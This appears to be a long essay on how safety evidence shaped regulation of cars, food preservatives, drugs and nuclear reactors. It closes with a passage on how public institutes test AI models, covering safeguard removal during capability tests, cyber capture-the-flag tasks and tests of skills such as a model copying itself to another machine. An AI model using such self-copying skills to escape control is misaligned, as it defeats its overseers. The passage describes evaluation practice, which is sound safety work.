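Garrett's *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* (1962) compared 8,606 older cars in the Cornell records with 5,529 newer ones. After Garrett adjusted for speed, area of impact and body style, front doors came open 33% less often in the newer cars, 40% fewer occupants were ejected, and dangerous or fatal injuries fell by 12%. He calculated that the newer latches had achieved about a third of what a perfect latch could, and would save about 1,800 lives a year once every car had them.

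People ejected from the newer cars were more likely to have dangerous or fatal injuries than those ejected from the older ones. The newer latches had kept doors shut mostly in milder crashes, so the ejections that still happened were the violent ones. The difference did not mean that the latches made ejection worse.

The evidence on seat belts was weaker. In a 1960 study with the state of California, Cornell found that belts reduced major and fatal injuries by about 35%, with perhaps two-thirds of that reduction coming from preventing ejection. Tourin and Garrett (1960), in *Safety belt effectiveness in rural California automobile accident*, reported that belts protected people mainly in rollovers. But only about 3% of the 54,000 cars in the California data had belts, and only a third of the people who had them were wearing them. People who bought and wore belts in the 1950s were probably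 more careful than average, and may have had milder crashes as a result.

### What the records left out

The project included a car only if somebody in it was hurt. This can hide the benefit of a safety device, because a car in which the device prevents every injury never enters the records. For example, if 1,000 old cars and 1,000 new ones crash, each carrying only a driver, 100 drivers might be hurt in the old cars, 20 of them seriously, and 60 in the new cars, 15 of them seriously. The new design would have cut serious injuries by a quarter, but the share of recorded drivers with serious injuries would rise from 20% to 25%.

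The sample was also heavily rural. Deaths on rural roads outnumbered deaths in cities by about 25 to 1 in Tourin's data, compared with a little over 6 to 1 nationally. Because the records included only crashes, they could not show whether safer cars changed how often people crashed, a question that became important in the 1970s.

The finding about ejection remains credible despite these problems because the difference in deaths was large, persisted after adjustment, and had an obvious mechanical explanation. The same records were much less reliable for small effects, or for devices that only cautious people chose.

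### Rocket sleds and staged collisions

A police officer at a crash could see how badly a car had crumpled but could not measure the force on the driver's chest, so researchers had to apply known forces to learn how much people can tolerate.

The Air Force began such experiments in 1947, with volunteers on a rocket-powered sled that ran on rails. According to Time's *Gs & Men*, the centrifuges of the time could imitate a turning aircraft but not a sudden stop. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, made many of the runs himself. On his fastest, in 1954, he reached 1,017 kilometers per hour (632 miles per hour) and stopped in about a second, enduring 46.2 g, according to Gizmodo. The average over one second would be 29 g, so 46.2 g is the peak.

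Stapp had therefore survived about twice the average force of the 30-mile-per-hour crash described earlier, and for much longer. A harness held him firmly, but few car passengers in 1954 were restrained that way. The result suggested that many people were dying in crashes well within what a restrained body could stand.

How much force a person can tolerate depends on its direction and duration, as PBS's *All About G Forces* explains. People can withstand much more force from front to back than from head to toe. Another Air Force volunteer endured 83 g, but for only 0.04 seconds.

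Tests on volunteers could not show where serious injury begins, because researchers could not deliberately expose them to forces that high. The volunteers were also mostly healthy servicemen. To study higher forces, Snyder (1963), in *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall*, returned to DeHaven's method and examined 137 people, aged from 1½ to 91, who had survived falls of up to 275 feet. This was a much better sample than DeHaven's eight, though it still left out everyone who had died. Mertz and Gadd (1971), in *Thoracic Tolerance to Whole-Body Deceleration*, instead measured the forces on a man making high dives, including one from 47 feet. They recommended a limit of 60 g on the chest for a tenth of a second, which engineers could compare with readings from a crash test dummy.

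The Air Force also paid the University of California and the University of Minnesota to stage car crashes. Researchers could choose the speed and angle, film the impact, and change one feature at a time. *Accidental Motorist Ejection and Door Latching Systems*, a paper from the mid-1960s, used full-scale collisions to identify five ways doors came open that had nothing to do with the strength of the latch. Garrett had little information about damaged locks, so he could count open doors but could not tell whether a latch had broken or a flailing passenger had caught the handle.

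He also pointed out that researchers found it hard to repeat a rollover exactly in crash tests, and that nobody could infer a person's injuries with confidence from the damage to a dummy. Carmakers had shown on their test tracks that the 1956 latches were stronger, but only the highway records could show that they reduced deaths.

### Voluntary changes and government purchases

Doctors were the first to press for action on Cornell's findings. In June 1954 the American Medical Association asked carmakers to consider fitting seat belts to all cars. In February 1955 the American College of Surgeons asked them for more, including doors that stay shut and interiors that absorb energy. That November a delegate from Michigan proposed that the medical association ask for federal regulation.

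Ford advertised safety features on its 1956 models and offered seat belts as an option. General Motors opposed the idea. Ford soon gave up the campaign, and the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Ronan disputes this, because one in seven buyers of new Fords had ordered belts, far more than the company expected. He thinks Ford's decision to give up the campaign delayed progress for almost a decade and may have helped bring about regulation.

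John Moore, who had replaced DeHaven as head of the Cornell project, wanted the government involved. In a WNYC radio discussion, *John O. Moore*, he discussed a House bill to reduce crash deaths and compared car safety rules to the federal regulation of food and drugs. In 1964 Congress passed a modest version of the idea, which required cars bought for federal use to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, would write the standards.

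Carmakers could avoid this law's requirements by not selling to the government, but building a separate version of a car for one customer was expensive. The law also made government engineers turn general findings about injuries into tests that a car could pass or fail, two years before Congress was ready to apply such tests to all carmakers.

### The 1966 act and the first standards

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of September 1966 gave the federal government power to set standards for all new cars. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety, and state objective criteria. In practice, regulators needed evidence of a specific danger and a repeatable way to test whether a car dealt with it. They could set the performance a car had to achieve but not its design. The act therefore avoided the mistake Congress made in 1852, when it in effect required Cadwallader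 Evans's safety guard.

The agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the first standards in 1967, and most took effect on January 1, 1968. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the main requirements of the period were a dual braking system, padding on the instrument panel, a windshield that resisted penetration, a steering column that absorbed energy, and a seat belt for every occupant. All but the brakes were meant to protect people during a crash.

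Federal steering column requirements grew out of injury research. Cornell's records had shown that the steering wheel was one of the main causes of injury. In older cars the column was a rigid pole ending in a narrow hub, and a frontal crash could push it toward the driver. General Motors' steering gear division developed a column that collapsed at a controlled rate, and by the 1967 model year it was also supplying the column to Chrysler and American Motors. The GSA wrote a test for the government's own cars, and federal regulators then applied the requirements to every new car.

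NHTSA evaluated the two steering column standards around 1980, using nationwide records of fatal accidents and a separate study of nearly 12,000 crashes. It estimated that the changes had reduced driver deaths in frontal crashes by 12%, with a plausible range of 8.5% to 15.5%, at a cost of about $10 per car. If every car had complied in 1978, about 1,300 fewer drivers would have died that year than if none had.

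In about half the crashes in which a driver hit the steering wheel hard, the steering column did not compress properly. Drivers often struck the column at an angle, which made its parts jam. The official test pushed almost straight along the column, so repeating it could not have shown how common this problem was. The agency suggested adding angled impacts to the test.

The research may not deserve all the credit for the 1966 act. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. In March 1966 the president of General Motors had to apologize at a Senate hearing because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life. The book and the scandal gave Congress a company to blame and gave the press a story to cover. Their effect was much like that of a focusing event, although no single crash was involved.

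The research had been public for more than ten years by then without producing a general law, so it was clearly not enough by itself. But Nader drew on it. In *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, he recalls reading the 1942 paper with fascination as a first-year law student and says its conclusion laid the basis for the later campaign. He also says the contrast between Cornell's work and the carmakers' inaction deeply impressed Congress. Nader was not a neutral witness, and he attributes Cornell's small budget to the US government without mentioning that Ford and Chrysler had contributed.

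Probably the scandal led Congress to act in 1966 and to make the rules compulsory, while the research shaped much of what the rules required. The 1964 purchasing law preceded Nader's book, and regulators could issue standards within months of the 1966 act because the GSA had already written tests. Carmakers deserve some of the credit too. NHTSA acknowledged that they had done or paid for much of the research behind the early standards, and that many cars already met them.

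### Lives saved

The newest official estimate comes from *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), where FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The analysis estimates that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved more than 860,000 lives in the United States between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. It puts their cost at just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars, mostly for equipment and extra fuel, and their benefits at $17.3 trillion, mostly the value placed on longer and healthier lives.

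NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the agency's standards with saving all 860,000 lives. The study itself credits them with 552,174, or 64%, and attributes the rest to equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily. In 1968 the standards accounted for only 143 of the 812 lives saved, because most of the useful equipment on the road predated the rules. They did not account for more than half of the lives saved in a year until 1986.

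The line between voluntary and required equipment is less clear than it looks in the figures. Carmakers may install equipment voluntarily because they expect a rule, and the GSA's standards gave them good reason to expect one. They might also have adopted some of the required equipment later without a rule.

Analysts arrive at such totals by working backward from the deaths that did occur. If a device prevents a fraction $e$ of the deaths that would otherwise happen, and $D$ people die in vehicles that have it, then the number of lives it saved is

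$$L = D\,\frac{e}{1-e}$$

The new steering columns cut driver deaths in frontal crashes by an estimated 12%, so for every 88 drivers who died in frontal crashes in cars with these columns, another 12 would have died without them. The analysts repeat this calculation for each technology, taking care not to count the same life twice.

In *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, Kahane (2015) gave an earlier estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that technologies for surviving a crash saved 561,460 of these lives, or 92%, including 329,715 saved by seat belts. Cornell had recommended belts in the 1950s, but they saved few lives until people wore them. About 90% of Americans in front seats now wear them, which owes a lot to state laws and public campaigns as well as to the federal standard.

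Such estimates depend heavily on what the analyst assumes would have happened without the safety measures. Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, estimated that all traffic safety measures together prevented 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015, as Jensen reported for the news service FairWarning. His count includes measures such as the enforcement of drunk driving laws, but these additional measures can hardly explain all of the nearly tenfold difference between the estimates.

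Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, thinks the American emphasis on vehicles was a mistake. On his website, Science Serving Society, he points out that traffic deaths fell by 50% in Canada and by only 16% in the United States over the period he compared, although people in both countries drove similar cars. The comparison is good evidence that the United States neglected other ways of saving lives, but it provides little evidence about whether safer cars helped, because both countries had them.

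### Peltzman's objection

The official method also assumes that people drive the same way however safe their car is. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster or pay less attention.

The number of deaths is the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of dying in each. If new equipment reduces that chance by 20%, a 25% rise in crashes cancels the benefit, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrians and cyclists would be worse off, because the equipment would not protect them in the additional crashes.

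Peltzman had an assistant use earlier trends to estimate what the death rate would have been without the 1966 regulations. He recalled in an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016) that the assistant could not find any benefit. Peltzman concluded that fewer occupants died in each crash but that there were more crashes, and that additional deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) was more cautious about part of this, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

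Neither the Cornell records nor NHTSA's evaluations could refute him, because both covered only crashes that had already happened. A study of that kind can correctly show that a collapsing steering column saves 12% of drivers in frontal crashes and still miss an increase in the number of such crashes.

Peltzman's own method had a different weakness, which the later estimates for steamboats share. It projected an earlier trend into years when much else was changing. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), Joksch reconstructed the regressions and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted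 Peltzman's result with several studies that found belts and federal standards had substantially reduced occupants' deaths.

Other economists then re-estimated the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but much larger engineering benefits. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offset. However, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the field and noted that most tests had found at least some offsetting behavior, but that those tests used totals for whole countries or states, which cannot show whether the drivers with safer cars were the ones taking more risks.

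Some drivers probably do take more risks in safer cars, as Peltzman argued, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit. The response likely varies with the equipment. Drivers can feel better brakes every day, but most have no idea whether their steering column will collapse or their door latch will hold in a crash, so they have little reason to drive differently. Any offset would still lower the official estimate of 552,000 lives saved by federal standards. If additional crashes canceled a quarter of the benefit, the estimate would fall to about 414,000.

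## Studies made before a disaster: food preservatives and nuclear reactors

Cornell's researchers could count injuries because thousands of people had already crashed. In 1902 Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, wanted to know whether food preservatives were making Americans ill. Nobody recorded who ate preservatives or how they felt afterwards, and many things besides borax in butter could upset people's digestion, so he fed the preservatives to volunteers. In 1972 engineers asked how often nuclear power plants would melt their fuel. They would have known about every case, but no American plant of the type in commercial use had ever had one, so they calculated an estimate.

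### Wiley's feeding trials

Food producers had used borax since the 1870s, mostly in meat and butter, according to the magazine Distillations. Meat companies argued that eating a little borax was better for people than accidentally eating rancid meat, a reasonable point before most homes had refrigeration. No federal law required anyone to show that borax was safe.

With money and permission from Congress, Wiley recruited young men from the department's staff and fed them in the basement of its Bureau of Chemistry, which he headed. They promised to follow his rules and, according to Mental Floss, gave up the right to sue the government if the food made them seriously ill. American Heritage describes six of them eating a normal ration with measured doses of boric acid, while the assistant surgeon-general made sure they did not get too much of it. A Washington Post reporter named the volunteers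 "the poison squad".

Each man first ate the same kind of food without preservatives for a while to give Wiley a baseline. He then ate food with the preservative for a period, followed by another period without it. The staff weighed what the men ate, recorded their weight, temperature and pulse, and analyzed their urine and feces. Wiley started with small doses and increased them until somebody had symptoms such as vomiting or dizziness. Men who fell ill left the trial until they felt better.

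Wiley published the results for borax and boric acid in 1904. Most men who took four or five grams a day lost their appetites and could not work. Wiley concluded that even half a gram a day was too much for a healthy man to eat regularly. In *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*, Wiley (1929) recalled that the trials continued until 1907 and covered seven substances, including salicylic acid, benzoic acid and sulfur dioxide.

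The trials were good evidence that large doses of borax make people ill, but much weaker evidence about the amounts in ordinary food. Wiley tested only about a dozen men at a time, all young and healthy, so he could not learn much about children or the sick. The men also knew what the trial was for. At first the cooks hid the borax in butter, but the volunteers worked out where it was and began to dislike butter, so Wiley switched to capsules. From then on they knew when they were taking it, and expecting to feel sick may well have reduced their appetite.

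Wiley extrapolated from large doses to small ones by arguing that the kidneys had to remove these chemicals and that any extra work would eventually damage them. He could not test this guess with his measurements. In 1909 a board of scientists appointed by President Theodore Roosevelt reported on its own feeding trials of sodium benzoate and found small doses harmless. American food companies may still add benzoate to food, but not borax. Wiley was probably right about borax and wrong about benzoate, and his method did not distinguish well between them.

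### The 1906 act and *The Jungle*

Congress could have seen final results for at most two of the seven substances before Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on June 30, 1906. The third report in the series, *Influence of Food Preservatives and Artificial Colors on Digestion and Health* (Wiley, Bigelow and Weber, 1907), covered sulfites and appeared almost 18 months after the act. Watson (2026), in *Saved by The Poison Squad*, writes that many of the first food safety laws arose after the volunteers became sick, which is only partly consistent with these dates.

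The trials did get newspapers to write about preservatives, and Wiley campaigned for the bill for years. The Senate passed it on February 21, 1906, a few days before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* appeared as a book. Sinclair described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and investigators sent by Roosevelt confirmed much of his account. The House passed the bill in June. The novel and the investigation probably explain the timing of the House vote better than the trials do, but they cannot explain the timing of the Senate's.

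Sinclair had more influence on the Meat Inspection Act, which Roosevelt signed on the same day. It put federal inspectors in the packing plants. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, explains that the largest packers first opposed inspection, then supported it to win back customers, and got Congress to make taxpayers cover the cost.

The food and drug act named none of the seven substances that Wiley studied. It banned food containing an added poisonous or harmful ingredient that might injure health, and left officials to prove in court that a particular ingredient qualified. In 1914 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Co.*, a case about bleached flour, that the government had to show that the added substance might make the flour harmful, not just that it was present. This made the dose the central question, and Wiley's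 trials answered that question least well.

Congress also left out cosmetics and medical devices. For drugs, the act dealt mainly with their contents and the accuracy of their labels. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not forbid false claims that a medicine worked. Most important, a company could sell a drug without testing it, and officials could intervene only once it was on the market.

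### The 1937 deaths and the 1938 act

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked well against bacterial infections. Doctors gave it as a tablet or powder until 1937, when the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version for patients who preferred one. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet industrial solvent that damages the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to check.

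More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had grown out of Wiley's bureau, sent inspectors to find every bottle. It could legally seize them because the company had called the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no clear authority to seize it.

Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 act since 1933, and after the deaths it added a rule for new drugs. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the FDA had a limited time to object. The act also covered cosmetics and medical devices.

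Testing the solvent on a few rats would have shown that it was deadly. Scientists had known how to do such a test for decades, so the elixir disaster did not result from a lack of technical knowledge. In 1938, testing a medicine before selling it went from a sensible precaution that companies could skip to a legal requirement, and an official had to read the results.

### WASH-740 and the liability law

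In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, as the Commerce Department had done with aviation. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from an accident. Congress was considering the Price-Anderson bill, which would limit the companies' liability for an accident, and asked the AEC how bad an accident could be.

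The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually known as WASH-740, considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that the reactor lost its cooling water and that both its emergency cooling and its containment building failed. They estimated where the wind would carry the radioactive material and how many people it would reach. Their worst-case estimate was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the same figures.

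The Atomic Energy Commission could not calculate how likely a reactor disaster was, so it asked experts, whose guesses were around one in a million per reactor per year. It conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act later in 1957. It capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, most of it government money. That was about 8% of the worst damage estimated in WASH-740. The study is a rare case of an investigation that came before nearly all of the industry it concerned. But Congress had asked about the cost of an accident, and the resulting law settled who would pay without making reactors any safer.

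*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the AEC's 1964 attempt to update WASH-740, which the agency came to regret. Reactors had become larger, so the estimate of deaths rose to about 45,000. Using very limited data, a contractor estimated that a major accident might happen once in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With the 1,000 reactors that officials expected, that would mean two accidents a year. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The AEC's staff considered these estimates useless, and the agency withheld the whole update until a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue in 1973.

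### Event trees and fault trees

Until 1966, reactor experts generally assumed that the containment building would hold even if the fuel melted. Then they realized that a large reactor's molten core might break through it. Since they could no longer say that a meltdown would do no harm outside the plant, they had to argue that one was very unlikely, which meant estimating its probability.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce the study. Some officials wanted it to "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, a commissioner, said he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. About 60 people worked for three years on the study, which cost $4 million. By the time they finished, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

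Their way of combining the chances of separate failures is called probabilistic risk assessment and relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree begins with the failure of one system and works back to everything that could have caused it.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years at a given plant. Two emergency pumps can each cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If both fail, the core melts, and the containment building then fails 1 time in 10. The event tree has four ends:

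| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| First pump works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 1 in 1,010 |
| First pump fails, second works | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 1 in 11 million |
| Both fail, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 100 million |

Adding the last two rows gives a rate of one core melt every 10 million years. Nobody could observe a rate that low, but a technician could measure how often pumps fail by testing them a few thousand times.

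The 1-in-100 figure for a pump comes from a fault tree. Suppose the motor breaks with probability 0.004, a valve sticks with probability 0.003, and the electricity is off with probability 0.003. Any one of these stops the pump, so the probability that it fails is about 0.01.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the pumps fail independently. If both run on the same electricity supply, they fail together whenever it is off. The chance that both fail is then

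$$0.003 + 0.997 \times 0.007^2 \approx 0.00305$$

where 0.007 is the chance that a pump fails for one of its own reasons. This is about 30 times the earlier figure of 0.0001, and the core now melts once in about 330,000 years. Adding a third pump on the same supply would appear to make a melt 100 times less likely if the analyst still assumed independence. In fact it would reduce the risk by less than 2%.

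An analyst who sees the shared supply can put it in both fault trees and get the right answer, but can't do this for shared causes that nobody has thought of. On March 22, 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some insulation. The fire burned through cables that served several safety systems. Builders had broken a rule requiring them to keep these cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 valves that kept the pressure low, and their only remaining source of cooling water was a small pump meant for something else, but they repaired the valves in time.

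### One in 20,000

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors officials expected by 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a melt each year. Rasmussen's team thought most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment would hold long enough for most of the radioactive material to settle inside. They estimated that an accident killing at least 1,000 people within about a year would happen once in 100 million reactor-years.

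According to Wellock, the probability surprised even Rasmussen. In May 1973 he had won the commissioners' approval with a rough estimate of one in a million for a melt with serious health effects, based mostly on the chance that the reactor vessel would burst. The finished analysis indicated that vessel failure contributed little to the risk. Most of the risk came from apparently minor events, such as small leaks and human errors, that escalated. Regulators had concentrated instead on the sudden break of a large pipe.

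Few readers got that far. The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers and reported that 100 of them were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. The summary also estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. Airplane crashes and fires cause few delayed deaths, so leaving such deaths out made reactors look safer by comparison. The summary also set well-measured risks, such as air travel, next to a calculated reactor risk that nobody could check.

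### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but were sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

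Rasmussen's team had allowed for a factor-of-5 error in either direction, which gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. Lewis and colleagues thought 5 was too small but could not say what the right number was. Operating experience was little help, because large American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by itself shows only that the rate was probably below one in 100 per reactor-year.

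The reviewers found that some errors overstated the risk and others understated it. The team had often chosen cautious values, as regulators tend to do, and had given operators little credit for improvising. But it had not dealt adequately with shared causes of failure, and the reviewers did not accept its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Some of the statistics were also wrong. An appendix on the Browns Ferry fire treated the loss of the last four pressure valves, after five and a half hours, as random, and calculated a 63% probability that it would have happened sooner. The valves had stopped working because they had used up their compressed air, as a car stops when it runs out of gas. The same formula would give a car that went 250 miles on one tank about a 14% chance of going 500 on the next.

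*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the American electricity industry's research institute, replied that the study's figures could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, and were more likely too pessimistic. But Frank von Hippel, a physicist among the reviewers, doubted that anyone could add up all the known and unknown ways such a complex machine could fail and be confident that the total was far below what experience had shown.

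The reviewers also had trouble checking the report, which was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and they often could not follow a calculation from one appendix to the next. On January 18, 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision, but it supported wider use of the method.

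### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the rising pressure, then stuck open. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) explains that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. The operators, who thought the system had too much water, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material got out.

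Rasmussen's team had found that unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error contributed a large part of the risk at the two plants it analyzed. Neither plant was the same make as Three Mile Island, and the team had not predicted the accident there, but the accident involved all three: an unplanned shutdown led to a small leak, which human error made much worse. In September 1978, before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had used these three factors as their example of findings that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect.

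The accident is also some evidence about the probability of a core melt. If a core melted once in 20,000 reactor-years on average, the chance of a melt within the first 400 or so would be about 2%. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, it would be about 10%. One event cannot establish a rate, and this was only a partial melt, but it fits the reviewers' opinion that the range was too narrow. The accident was more consistent with the team's estimate that most melts would do little harm outside the plant.

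Lewis and colleagues thought the study had probably underrated how much operators would help in an emergency, as operators had at Browns Ferry. But the Kemeny Commission concluded that poorly trained operators at Three Mile Island had turned a minor incident into a serious one. It also blamed the control room, which gave no direct indication that the cooling water was turning to steam. The commission suggested that designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much, and had neglected slow leaks, in which operators have time to make mistakes.

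### Who had to act on the finding

The NRC did fix one problem before the accident. In one type of reactor, a particular valve contributed most to the risk of a meltdown, and the reactors that had it were already safer by 1978. A faulty valve is easy to fix because an engineer can replace it. Acting on the general finding about small leaks and human error was harder because it required new training, new control rooms and different research, and no single person was responsible for all of that.

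The NRC had the legal power to require these changes, but it did not have to respond to a finding. The Kemeny Commission found it preoccupied with licensing plants. If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC labeled it "generic" and could license each new plant without solving it. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations of the accident, reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had not thought most of them important. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, a new drug stayed off the market until its maker had sent in the evidence, so a danger could be ignored only if somebody at the FDA decided to ignore it.

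About 50 commercial reactors were running when WASH-1400 came out, and the NRC already had detailed rules for them. Closing or rebuilding plants because of a disputed calculation would have been very expensive. This is another reason the study changed practice mainly after the Three Mile Island accident, which gave officials a reason to use it to reshape the existing system of regulation.

The attack on the study's numbers also mattered, because a probability estimate is reliable only if the measurements behind it are. In 1969 a consultant warned that reactors might fail to shut down in an emergency about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric, which built reactors, calculated the chance as less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called such figures "fake probabilities". Engineers can test a shutdown system a thousand times but not 400 trillion times.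 A shared defect had also already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Data on pumps and valves were fairly good by comparison, but data on how people behave in an emergency were poor.

Wiley could measure a dose to a fraction of a gram and record what happened to the man who took it, but he had no tested account of how a preservative harmed the body, so he could not say what a smaller dose would do. Rasmussen's team had almost the opposite problem. It knew how heat melts fuel and could trace the steps leading up to a melt, so its ranking of the dangers was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful. People who test AI models before release have to consider both problems.

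After the accident, the Kemeny Commission recommended ongoing studies of accident probabilities, focusing particularly on small leaks, multiple failures and human error. The NRC wrote some of WASH-1400's findings into its rules. In 1988 it asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and in 1989 it published a draft assessment of five plants to update Rasmussen's work. This time, the NRC commissioned a peer review before it relied on the results.

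## Tests of AI models by public institutes

Testers of AI models have advantages that Wiley and Rasmussen lacked. The model already exists, so testers don't have to calculate its behavior from the failure rates of its parts, and they can run it thousands of times without making a volunteer ill. They find it much harder to predict from those runs how the model will behave once millions of people use it for unplanned purposes.

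### How an evaluation runs

Public institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, under which developers let them send requests to the models. They need no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. After the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the American center, then still called CAISI, ran a copy on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

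The testers then decide which safeguards to leave on. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate filters that screen requests and answers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the abilities of American models without these filters, since a blocked answer would have hidden what a model could do. It tested the models' safeguards on the versions the public uses.

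Cyberattacks are the easiest hazard to test because a computer can do the scoring. In a capture-the-flag task, it checks whether the model has broken into a practice system and retrieved a hidden piece of data. Biological hazards are harder to test because nobody can responsibly let a novice make a dangerous virus to see whether a model's instructions work. Testers instead use exam questions, or compare the plans of novices who have a model with those of novices who have only the internet. For loss of human control, testers use a closed environment to test each of the skills involved, such as copying a model onto another machine.

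Elicitation can change a score considerably. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answers to mathematics problems, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in five is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

An attacker who can keep trying should look at the 67%, while a company that wants a reliable assistant should look at the 20%.

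Some tests give partial credit. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, contains 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earns up to 16 flags for each, from crashing the program to running an attacker's code. To combine such tests into one measure of ability, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. In its simplest form, a model of ability $a$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability $p$, where

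$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(a-b)/400}$$

A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, so it would succeed about 91% of the time on tasks that the weaker model solves half the time.

Finally, the testers report to officials and to the developer, which may fix a weakness before release. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 but, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

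### Ability, safeguards and tendencies

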